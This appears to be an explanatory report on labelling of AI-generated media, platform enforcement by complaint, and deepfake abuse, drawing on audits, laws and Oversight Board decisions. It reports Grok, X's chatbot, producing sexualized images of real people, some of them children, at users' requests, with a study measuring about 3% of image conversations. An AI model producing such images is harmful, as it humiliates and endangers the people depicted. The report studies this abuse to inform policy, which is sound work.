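Account penalties would not have helped with one clip in the study, which showed a huge explosion. The YouTube channel that made it specialises in AI-generated explosions and had disclosed how it was made. Other people then copied the clip without the disclosure and posted it on TikTok and elsewhere as real footage from Iran.

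Labels were even scarcer on content that fact-checkers judged false or misleading. Science Feedback's *What our second measurement says about misinformation on major platforms in Europe* covers an October 2025 sample from six platforms in France, Spain, Poland and Slovakia. AI-generated images or video appeared in 24% of the misleading posts on TikTok and 19% of those on YouTube. Across all six platforms, 16.5% of AI-generated misinformation had a visible label. The published breakdown is 14% for TikTok, 1.8% for Facebook and 0.9% for YouTube. These figures sum to roughly the total, so they appear to be shares of the whole sample rather than each platform's own labelling rate.

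The contrast with the earlier TikTok results makes sense if people who use AI to mislead have the most to lose from a label. Science Feedback describes a growing number of videos that impersonate real doctors or invent them, and few viewers would take health advice from a doctor labeled "AI-generated". But the comparison is rough because the two studies covered different countries and months, and Stanusch and colleagues counted hashtags as disclosures.

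### What label laws require of platforms

Governments have begun to require labels, but they differ on whether a platform must check what users upload. The table shows the position in early December 2026.

| Place | Duty of a platform that only hosts the content | In force since |
|---|---|---|
| China | Check metadata and label content that is marked, declared or suspected as AI-generated | September 1, 2025 |
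| India | Label AI-generated content; large platforms must also ask uploaders for a declaration and verify it | February 20, 2026 |
| EU, under Article 50 of the AI Act | None | Duties on others began on August 2, 2026 |
| California | Large platforms must detect and display provenance data, and not knowingly remove it | Not until January 1, 2027 |

China's labelling measures give platforms the most guidance on uncertain cases. If a file's metadata identifies it as AI-generated, the platform must label it prominently as such. If the metadata doesn't but the uploader declares AI use, the label must say that the content may be AI-generated. If neither applies but the platform detects signs of AI, it can label the item as suspected AI-generated content. Platforms therefore don't have to make a yes-or-no decision on weak evidence, though labelling a genuine video as suspected AI could still do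 harm.

India requires social media platforms to label AI-generated images and videos prominently. Those with more than five million users must also have uploaders declare whether a post is synthetic, according to LexisNexis, and must check the answer before the post goes live, according to SCC Online's *IT Rules 2026* (2026). Platforms must also stop users from removing labels or embedded metadata. They have three hours to remove unlawful content after receiving a valid order or notice, according to Hogan Lovells' *India introduces mandatory labelling for AI and 3-hour takedown for illegal content*. The law therefore demands proactive enforcement for labels. Platforms will struggle to comply fully, since the best image detector in Yu and colleagues' tests missed 40% of the fakes. None of the audits described above set out to test compliance in India or China.

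In the EU, Article 50 requires companies that provide AI generators to mark their output in a machine-readable way, and requires "deployers" (those who use AI professionally) to label deepfakes visibly. It also covers some AI-generated text on matters of public interest. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) state that a platform that merely disseminates other people's content is not a deployer. The Commission "strongly encouraged" such platforms to preserve marks and labels, but Article 50 doesn't oblige them to. The guidelines are not binding, and the EU's top court could interpret the law differently.

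Individuals who make deepfakes for personal use are exempt too, even if they post them on social media. The exemption ends when someone regularly earns money from the activity, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*. Many of the specialised TikTok accounts might therefore have to label their deepfakes today, but a hobbyist who posted the same video would not. National authorities, which do most of the enforcement, would first have to find out who runs an account and whether it makes money.

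These limits make it less likely that platforms demoted AI content in the summer of 2026 to comply with Article 50, because they had no duty under it as hosts. They do have duties under it when they supply a generator or make deepfakes themselves. The Digital Services Act separately requires the largest platforms to reduce systemic risks, and lists prominent marking of deceptive deepfakes as one possible measure. Regulators can therefore press a platform over its labelling as a whole, but the Act does not make each missing label a violation.

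Parliament and the member states changed the timetable shortly before the duties began. The amending law, Regulation 2026/1744 (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, 2026), gave generators already on the market until December 2, 2026 to start marking their output, while newer ones had to comply from August 2 (Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, 2026). Nobody has to label content made before August 2.

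It is too early to know how well companies are complying in the EU, because all the audits above predate Article 50 and the extension for older generators ended only days ago. Experts warned that technical gaps and a lack of common standards could undermine enforcement, according to Euronews' *The EU is forcing tech companies to label deepfakes. Will it work?* (2026). The mismatch between Google's and Pinterest's versions of C2PA metadata is an example of what could go wrong.

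Companies can sign a voluntary code to help show that they comply. The European Commission lists Google, Meta and Microsoft, which owns LinkedIn, as signatories of the section on marking AI output. None of them appeared on its list for the section on visible labels, and TikTok, X and Pinterest appeared on neither list. A company can comply without signing, so this is weak evidence of their intentions. When Meta signed, it warned that a growing array of labels could end up "overwhelming people", according to PPC Land's *Meta faces 3% turnover fines in 5 days*. That is a reasonable concern about design, but Instagram's audit results suggest that it shows too few labels.

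Since August 2, 2026, California has required large AI providers to offer a free tool that detects their own output, according to the timetable in Orrick's *California delays its AI Transparency Act and passes new content laws* (2025). From January 1, 2027, large platforms must look for provenance data in the content they distribute, tell users when it is there and let them inspect it, according to LexBlog's summary. California Legislature's *California AB 853 (California AI Transparency Act)* also forbids platforms to knowingly remove this data where keeping it is technically feasible. These duties address the failures that Indicator found, but they do not cover files that arrive without provenance data or require platforms to verify what uploaders claim.

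The fake explosion shows how much it matters which law applies. If a hobbyist made a similar clip with a new generator today, EU law would require the generator's provider to mark the file, but it would not require the hobbyist or a platform hosting the clip to label it. From January, a large platform in California would have to display the mark if it survived. If somebody uploaded a screen recording of the clip instead, the mark might well be gone. Only the Indian and Chinese rules would still require the platform to act, and both would work only if the uploader was honest or the detector was good.

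### What a missing label tells viewers

A label informs the people who see it, but partial labelling also affects how they read everything else. If a share *a* of items is AI-generated and a share *m* of those carries a label, the chance that an unlabelled item is AI-generated is:

*a*(1 − *m*) / (1 − *am*)

This assumes that nobody labels genuine items by mistake. The table uses the TikTok search results, in which about 25% of videos contained AI imagery.

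| Share of AI items with a label | Chance that an unlabelled item is AI-generated |
|---|---|
| 0% | 25% |
| 16.5% | 22% |
| 50% | 14% |
| 90% | 3% |

If 50% of AI-generated videos are labelled, roughly the share Stanusch and colleagues found, a viewer who assumes every unlabelled video is real will be wrong about one in seven of them. At 16.5%, the labelling rate for AI-generated misinformation, viewers can infer almost nothing from a missing label, though they may still treat it as informative. IPTC reports that Maurice Jakesch, who studies computational social science at Bauhaus University in Weimar, warned that inconsistent labelling "may have unexpected consequences on online trust".

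Experiments on news labels have produced conflicting results about whether labelling some items makes the unlabelled ones more credible. In 2020, Gordon Pennycook and colleagues reported an "implied truth effect", in which putting warnings on some false headlines made people rate the false headlines without warnings as more accurate. Wu and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Sietsema and colleagues in which unlabelled misinformation gained no such credibility. Both studies concerned warnings about accuracy, whereas an AI label describes only how something was made. People might therefore draw a weaker conclusion from its absence, or they might assume that a video without one came from a camera. Researchers could test this by showing people the same feed of real and AI-generated items with none, half or nearly all of the AI items labelled, and asking which of the unlabelled items were real.

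When Pennycook and colleagues also marked some true headlines as verified, the implied truth effect disappeared, presumably because people no longer took a missing label as a sign of approval. California's law will similarly require platforms to show when provenance data indicates that a camera captured an image, as well as when it indicates AI. Viewers could then distinguish files with a record of AI use, files with a record from a camera, and files with no record. The last group would include most older photographs and any AI-generated video whose uploader had removed the marks, so viewers would have to learn to read a missing record as "unknown".

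## What reactive enforcement does to the control of misuse

A viewer who learns to treat a missing record as "unknown" may be harder to fool with a fake video. That doesn't help a woman whose face someone has put into a sexual image, because the image can humiliate her even if everyone knows it is fake. She needs the platform to take the image down or, better, to stop it from appearing. A platform that waits for complaints can only take it down after somebody has seen it.

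### How much a late removal can prevent

Posts on fast-moving networks get most of their views within hours. In *The Half-Life of a Tweet* (2023), Pfeffer, Matter and Sargsyan repeatedly checked the view counts of the same Twitter posts. They estimated that the median post gets half of its views in about 80 minutes. After a day, about 95% of posts were getting hardly any new views.

If the rate at which an image gains views halves every 80 minutes, removing it three hours after posting prevents only about a fifth of its views. Removal usually takes longer than that. Platforms in the US and Britain have 48 hours after a report to remove a non-consensual intimate image, according to the Oversight Board's *Reported AI-Generated Sexualized Video*. Even removals after copyright complaints in the audit of X took about 20 hours on average.

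Those figures understate what removal achieves, because the most damaging posts tend to spread for longer than the median post. Removal also limits copying. Suppose users copy each post of an image *c* times a day while it is up, and the platform removes every post after *t* days. Each post then leads to *ct* new ones. At one copy every two days, removal after three days means each post leads to 1.5 new ones on average, so the image keeps spreading even though the platform removes every post. Removal after one day reduces that average to 0.5, and copying stops after about two posts in total. Hash matching limits copying further because it can block identical copies at upload.

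Neither helps against new images. If an abuser makes ten fakes of the same woman every day and each stays up for two days, she has to file ten reports a day, and about 20 fakes are online at any time even if the platform acts on every report.

### The sexualized images that Grok made

Grok is a chatbot made by Elon Musk's AI company, xAI. It has been part of X since December 2024, and users can address it in a public thread and get a public reply. In December 2025, xAI let it edit images. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit, estimated that Grok generated millions of sexualized images of real people, some of them children, over the following weeks (cited in Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*, 2026). Musk promoted the trend at one point, according to Techdirt's *xAI, Which Is Being Sued Over Grok’s CSAM Problem, Sues a User* (2026).

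On January 7, 2026, Bloomberg reported that Grok was producing thousands of images of undressed people an hour. Two days later, X limited image generation and editing through the Grok account to paying subscribers. On January 14, it announced technical restrictions meant to stop users from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing. The European Commission opened a formal investigation of X under the Digital Services Act in early 2026, and in February, 61 privacy authorities jointly warned about image generators built into social media.

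X restricted the tool only after weeks of abuse and prominent press coverage. The dates do not show whether reporters, regulators or victims had the most influence on that decision. xAI could have foreseen the problem before launch, because apps that "undress" people in photographs had existed since at least 2019.

The lawsuits that followed are about who is responsible. On July 14, xAI sued a South Carolina man in federal court, alleging that he broke its terms of service by using Grok to make child sexual abuse material. Police had arrested him in February on charges of sexually exploiting minors. *Musk’s xAI sues Grok user over sexualized ‘deepfakes’* (Brittain, 2026) describes the case as one of the first that an AI company has brought against its own user over explicit material.

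xAI also faces suits that argue the opposite, as Stanciuc (2026), in *xAI’s first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible*, points out. One proposed class action in California alleges that the company knowingly lets Grok make non-consensual sexual images and then trains the chatbot on them, according to Law360's *XAI Trained Grok On Child Sex Abuse Images, Survivor Says*. If courts put the responsibility mainly on users, xAI will have less legal reason to restrict the tool any further. Suing users one at a time is also about as reactive as enforcement can be.

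### What researchers found after the limits

Fontana and colleagues collected about two million public Grok conversations between February 19 and March 27, 2026, more than a month after X announced its restrictions. X had declined their request for research access under the Digital Services Act, so they used ten accounts of their own to sample Grok's latest replies at random times.

Grok generated an image in 50,041 of the conversations that could be analyzed. An AI model flagged 2,643 of these as cases where Grok had made a sexualized image of a real person at a user's request. A human reviewer confirmed 1,526, or 3.05% of the 50,041. In 57 of the confirmed cases, the user claimed to be the person in the picture, and excluding them lowers the share to 2.94%. At about 3%, every million conversations in which Grok generated an image would include some 30,000 such sexualized images.

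The 3% is a share of the conversations in which Grok made an image. Because the sample leaves out requests that Grok refused without making one, the figure does not measure the share of abusive requests that succeeded. The researchers also had no comparable data from before January, so they could not tell whether the restrictions had reduced the abuse. Confirmed cases still appeared throughout the five weeks, and on the worst day they made up just over 6% of image conversations.

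The true share could be somewhat higher or lower. A single reviewer made the final decisions, to spare other people from seeing the material, and what counts as intimate is partly a matter of judgment. If 1% of the conversations the AI model did not flag were missed cases, those 470 or so would bring the share to about 4%. Google, which offers competing image generators, partly funded the work through an unrestricted gift, but the counting method is public, so the funding is a weak reason to doubt the result.

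About 81% of the people targeted appeared to be women. Celebrities made up 24% of targets and private individuals 23%. These shares are rough because the model that sorted people into public roles was right only 52% of the time. The researchers think the share of private individuals is, if anything, too low. Most private individuals have nobody watching for images of them, so a system that depends on complaints will serve them worst.

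The requests came from only 839 users. Nine of them accounted for a fifth of the cases, and the 170 who made more than one request accounted for 56%. If X had suspended each user after the first confirmed case, 687 of the 1,526 cases, or 45%, would not have come from those accounts. X could have found the evidence in Grok's public replies without a complaint from any victim. Some suspended users would have opened new accounts, but the subscription requirement would have made that more expensive.

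### Why a built-in generator differs from a host

When someone makes a fake elsewhere and uploads it, the platform receives a finished file and has to work out where it came from. On X, Grok made the image and posted it, so X didn't need an AI detector to know its origin. xAI's software also had the user's request and the original photograph before it generated the new image.

The software still could not determine whether the person in the photograph had consented, but xAI could have made it refuse every sexualized edit of a real person. In the study's sample, that would have blocked 1,469 cases that apparently involved someone else, along with 57 people who claimed to be editing pictures of themselves. Some of the people pictured in the 1,469 cases may have consented, though it seems unlikely that many did.

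A real filter would also make mistakes. If xAI had blocked everything that the researchers' AI model flagged, it would have stopped those 1,469 cases and 1,174 others, which is about 0.8 wrong refusals for each right one. The wrong refusals would have affected 2.3% of image conversations. Wrongly refusing to edit a picture does much less harm than removing a lawful post, let alone publicly displaying a sexualized image of a stranger. These figures are a best case, since users would presumably look for ways around such a filter, but they make it hard to argue that a platform cannot tell what breaks its rules.

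Charging for the feature was a weaker response. According to an independent audit of 43 incidents, which Fontana and colleagues summarize, X's paywall made money from image generation without addressing the risk. A paywall reduces casual misuse, and payment records may help police identify offenders, but it doesn't stop anyone willing to pay.

Complaint-based laws were also poorly suited to controlling this misuse. The Take It Down Act did not require platforms to remove non-consensual intimate images until May 2026, and it does not require a platform to stop its own chatbot from making more. The EU has since agreed to prohibit AI systems that generate such images.

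### What happens when victims report

Qiwei Li, who led the audit of X, and colleagues studied how victims report intimate images and presented the work at CHI 2026, a conference on human-computer interaction. According to Fontana and colleagues, Li's team found that platforms' reporting processes are often opaque, hostile and ineffective. An Instagram case that the Oversight Board decided in 2026 illustrates these problems.

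In September 2025, an Instagram user posted an eight-second video of a woman in a tight dress, with her underwear visible in a few frames. Meta's software flagged it the next day as potentially harmful and likely to spread, but nobody reviewed it. Two users reported it a few days later, and one appealed when it stayed up, but nobody at Meta reviewed the reports or the appeal either. The company's specialists looked at the video only after the Oversight Board asked about it, and they decided to leave it up for adults. Meta's proactive search and its complaint system both failed in this case because nobody reviewed what they flagged.

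The user who appealed said that the video was AI-generated and impersonated a friend. Meta told the Board that it would have removed the video if the friend had reported it herself, because her report would have shown that she was real and objected. But she had already closed her account. The user said that the person who posted the video kept making sexualized content with her image anyway.

Meta also accepts evidence from police, news media and trusted partners. It does not generally rely on reports from friends, because it cannot verify that they speak for the person shown, and false reports could lead it to remove images that consenting adults chose to share. The concern is reasonable, but the practice leaves out anyone who does not know about an image or cannot bear to report it.

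The Board ordered the video's removal and recommended that Meta treat AI-generated sexualized impersonation as non-consensual by default, give it a separate category in reporting and appeal forms, and let users name trusted friends or relatives who can report on their behalf. With a separate category, Meta might have learned more about this video from the two users who reported it as pornography. Treating such impersonation as non-consensual would probably help the most people, though Meta would still have to establish that a video is AI-made and shows a real person. Naming friends or relatives helps only people who have an account and do so in time, so it might not have helped this woman.

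Delayed enforcement can lead to harm far more serious than embarrassment. The Digital Rights Foundation, a Pakistani non-profit, told the Board about Pakistani women living in Italy and Britain who were targets of AI-generated image abuse and later victims of honor killings.

### Deceptive videos and the Oversight Board

In November 2025, a Facebook user posted a fabricated video in which a Labour councillor in Scotland seemed to excuse rapes by refugees. The councillor and another person reported it. Nobody at Meta reviewed either report or the appeals that followed, according to the Oversight Board's *AI Video Faking UK Politician's Immigration Views* (2026). The video and the album that contained it drew more than 5,000 views. The Board ordered Meta to remove the video on September 17, 2026, about ten months after it appeared.

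This complaint had everything reactive enforcement needs, namely an identifiable victim, a specific post and a prompt report. Once Meta's staff reviewed the video, they still left it up. According to Meta's *AI Video Faking UK Politician’s Immigration Views* (2026), the company does not protect adult public figures from unwanted manipulated images. Meta also judged that the video attacked only some refugees and seemed intended as comedy, so it did not merit even an AI label.

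Most Board members thought the video broke Meta's rule on hateful conduct, because it accused refugees as a group of sexual crimes. If it had not been hateful, they would have left it up with a "High Risk AI" label. A convincing fake of the same councillor announcing a tax rise would therefore probably stay online. One minority preferred a milder label, while another would have removed the video as misinformation, partly because Meta applies so few AI labels.

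On the same day, the Board ordered Meta to remove an altered interview with a young Muslim woman who campaigns on women's health. The fake shows her claiming a new official health role and giving dietary advice while eating junk food. Meta had left it up because its rule on manipulated images does not cover fabricated actions, according to Meta's *AI-Generated Video of Female Campaigner* (2026).

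The Board called Meta's rules on deepfakes "consistently and fundamentally inadequate" (Constantin, 2026, *Oversight Board says Meta's deepfake rules are fundamentally inadequate*). Across the two cases, it made nine recommendations and gave Meta 60 days to respond. It wants tougher penalties for accounts that repeatedly share harmful deepfakes, wider use of high-risk labels, and priority for reported AI content (Bell, 2026, *Oversight Board says Meta's rules for AI deepfakes*). Priority would have helped the councillor get a review, but not necessarily a removal.

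Meta agreed to remove the campaigner's video within seven days and to act on identical content in the same context where that is technically and operationally possible. A new fake of the same woman would need a new complaint.

Complaints had even less effect on a fabricated video of damaged buildings in Haifa, Israel, which circulated during the war between Israel and Iran in June 2025. It drew more than 700,000 views on an account that posed as a news outlet but belonged to someone in the Philippines, according to Engadget's *The Oversight Board says Meta needs new rules for AI-generated content* (2026). After receiving reports, Meta declined to remove the video or label it as high risk. The Oversight Board overturned the decision not to label it in March 2026, about nine months after the war.

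In that case, GMX reports, the Board told Meta to find and label such videos itself instead of waiting for complaints or relying on uploaders to disclose AI use. The Oversight Board's *AI-Generated Video in Israel-Iran Conflict* (2026) also calls for a separate set of rules on AI-generated content. Meta again promised to act on "identical" posts "in the same context". Meta has a commercial reason to do no more. According to the Oversight Board's *Meta Should Move Faster and Bolder on AI Content*, wartime fakes earn money for the people who post them, and the platforms' engagement-driven business model helps sustain these fakes.

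The Board's decisions show that a report can fail even when it is accurate and comes from the person harmed. They cannot establish how often Meta mishandles reports, because the Board picks only a few cases from a very large number of appeals.

### Which misuse complaints can control

Complaints work best when someone knows that an item is false or unauthorized, has a reason to report it, and can stop later copies by reporting the first.

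| Misuse | Who is likely to complain | What a complaint leaves untouched |
|---|---|---|
| Copies of a known intimate image | The person shown, or a helpline | Views before the first report |
| New fakes of the same person | The person shown, if she finds them | Every later fake |
| A fake statement by a politician | The politician or her supporters | People who have already believed it |
| Invented war footage | Fact-checkers and skeptical viewers | Most of the audience |
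| Scam advertisements with a celebrity's face | The celebrity, or people who have lost money | The next advertisement |

Enforcement based on complaints works best against known images, provided that the platform uses hash matching and reviews the first report quickly. Political fakes are harder to control because even prompt removal does not ensure that everyone who saw a video learns it was false. A platform that removes every clip a politician objects to will also remove satire and genuine but embarrassing footage. A quick label may be the best that a platform can do, but the councillor's complaint did not lead even to a label.

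Removing scams only after people complain does little to stop them, because scammers can replace them cheaply. Suppose a fake advertisement costs $20 to make and place and brings in $100 a day. If the platform removes it after two days, the scammer has made $180 and can post another. The platform would have to remove it within about five hours to make it unprofitable, and many victims take longer than that to realize they have lost money.

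Meta has been testing facial recognition against scams that use celebrities' faces, according to Engadget's *The Oversight Board says Meta isn't doing enough*. When the Board criticized Meta's record on such scams, the company replied that many of the claims were "simply inaccurate". Unlike hash matching, face matching can catch a new advertisement that nobody has reported. It works only for faces that Meta has on file, so it would not catch a scam that uses an invented doctor. For scams like that, a platform could check who is paying before it runs an advertisement, since every advertiser has to provide a means of payment.

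### Steps before the image reaches a platform

The clearest evidence for acting earlier comes from the companies that build generators. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025) compares two image generators from 2022. OpenAI kept DALL-E 2 on its own servers, filtered sexual material out of the training data, blocked some requests and suspended suspicious accounts. Researchers later got some sexual images out of it, but Kamachee and colleagues found no evidence that anyone had used it at scale to make intimate images of particular people. Four months after DALL-E 2's release, another company released a comparable model that anyone could download, with much weaker safeguards. Versions of that model became effective tools for this abuse.

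Two products are a small sample, and because they differed in both access and filtering, the comparison cannot show which mattered more. The growth in abuse since then is clearer. The main US center for missing and exploited children received 4,700 reports involving generative AI in 2023 and 67,000 in 2024. That total includes other kinds of exploitation, and some of the rise may reflect better reporting. A company can add safeguards to a service it runs, as X did with Grok, but it cannot recall a model that people have already downloaded. The most useful safeguards for downloadable models are therefore those that developers build in before release.

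Closing a major site has achieved less. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro found no overall drop in deepfake activity on three other forums after the House voted on the Take It Down Act and MrDeepfakes closed. The table shows how far each kind of activity differed from the level they expected without those events.

| Forum and activity | Average weekly difference | Clearly more than chance? |
|---|---|---|
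| First unnamed forum, deepfake posts | +737 | Yes |
| First unnamed forum, newly active contributors | +111 | Yes |
| Second unnamed forum, posts tagged as AI-generated | +103 | Yes |
| Second unnamed forum, newly active contributors of such posts | +11 | Yes |
| Second unnamed forum, posts tagged as fakes | +17 | No |
| Second unnamed forum, posts tagged as celebrities | −65 | No |
| 4chan, posts in a section used mostly for deepfake requests | +3,294 | Uncertain |

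The result for 4chan is uncertain because the researchers had only nine comparable sections, so a section would show the largest rise of the ten by chance one time in ten. The site had also been offline for 11 days shortly before the vote. The fall in celebrity posts on the second forum might mean that users made fewer of them, or only that they stopped tagging them.

Migration from MrDeepfakes probably explains only part of the increase. That site collected 48,734 posts over about seven years, averaging about 134 a week, while the first forum alone gained 737 a week, though MrDeepfakes may have been much busier near the end. Image generators were also improving in 2025, which would increase deepfake posts without affecting the other pornographic sections that the researchers used for comparison.

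Earlier closures had similar results. MrDeepfakes opened a week after Reddit banned its main deepfake community in 2018. Two large sex-advertising sites stopped operating soon after Congress passed FOSTA that year, and within months advertising and traffic had grown on offshore sites beyond the reach of US law. Research on other kinds of banned communities has found more mixed results. Some bans reduced activity on the original platform, while others moved it to less visible places.

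Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole*, argue that removing one image, model or app at a time fails because another soon takes its place. They map 11 kinds of technology that support the abuse, including training data, app stores, advertising, search engines and payment services. The map shows where companies and governments could intervene, but they do not measure which interventions work best.

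Payment companies can sometimes get a business to change its rules, as may have happened at Civitai, but many sites find other income. US state attorneys general have also written to payment companies and search engines about sexual deepfakes. Hiding a forum from search results would hardly affect its regular users, who already know where it is, but it could slow recruitment. The first forum in the study gained 111 more newly active contributors a week than the researchers expected, and some may have found it through search.
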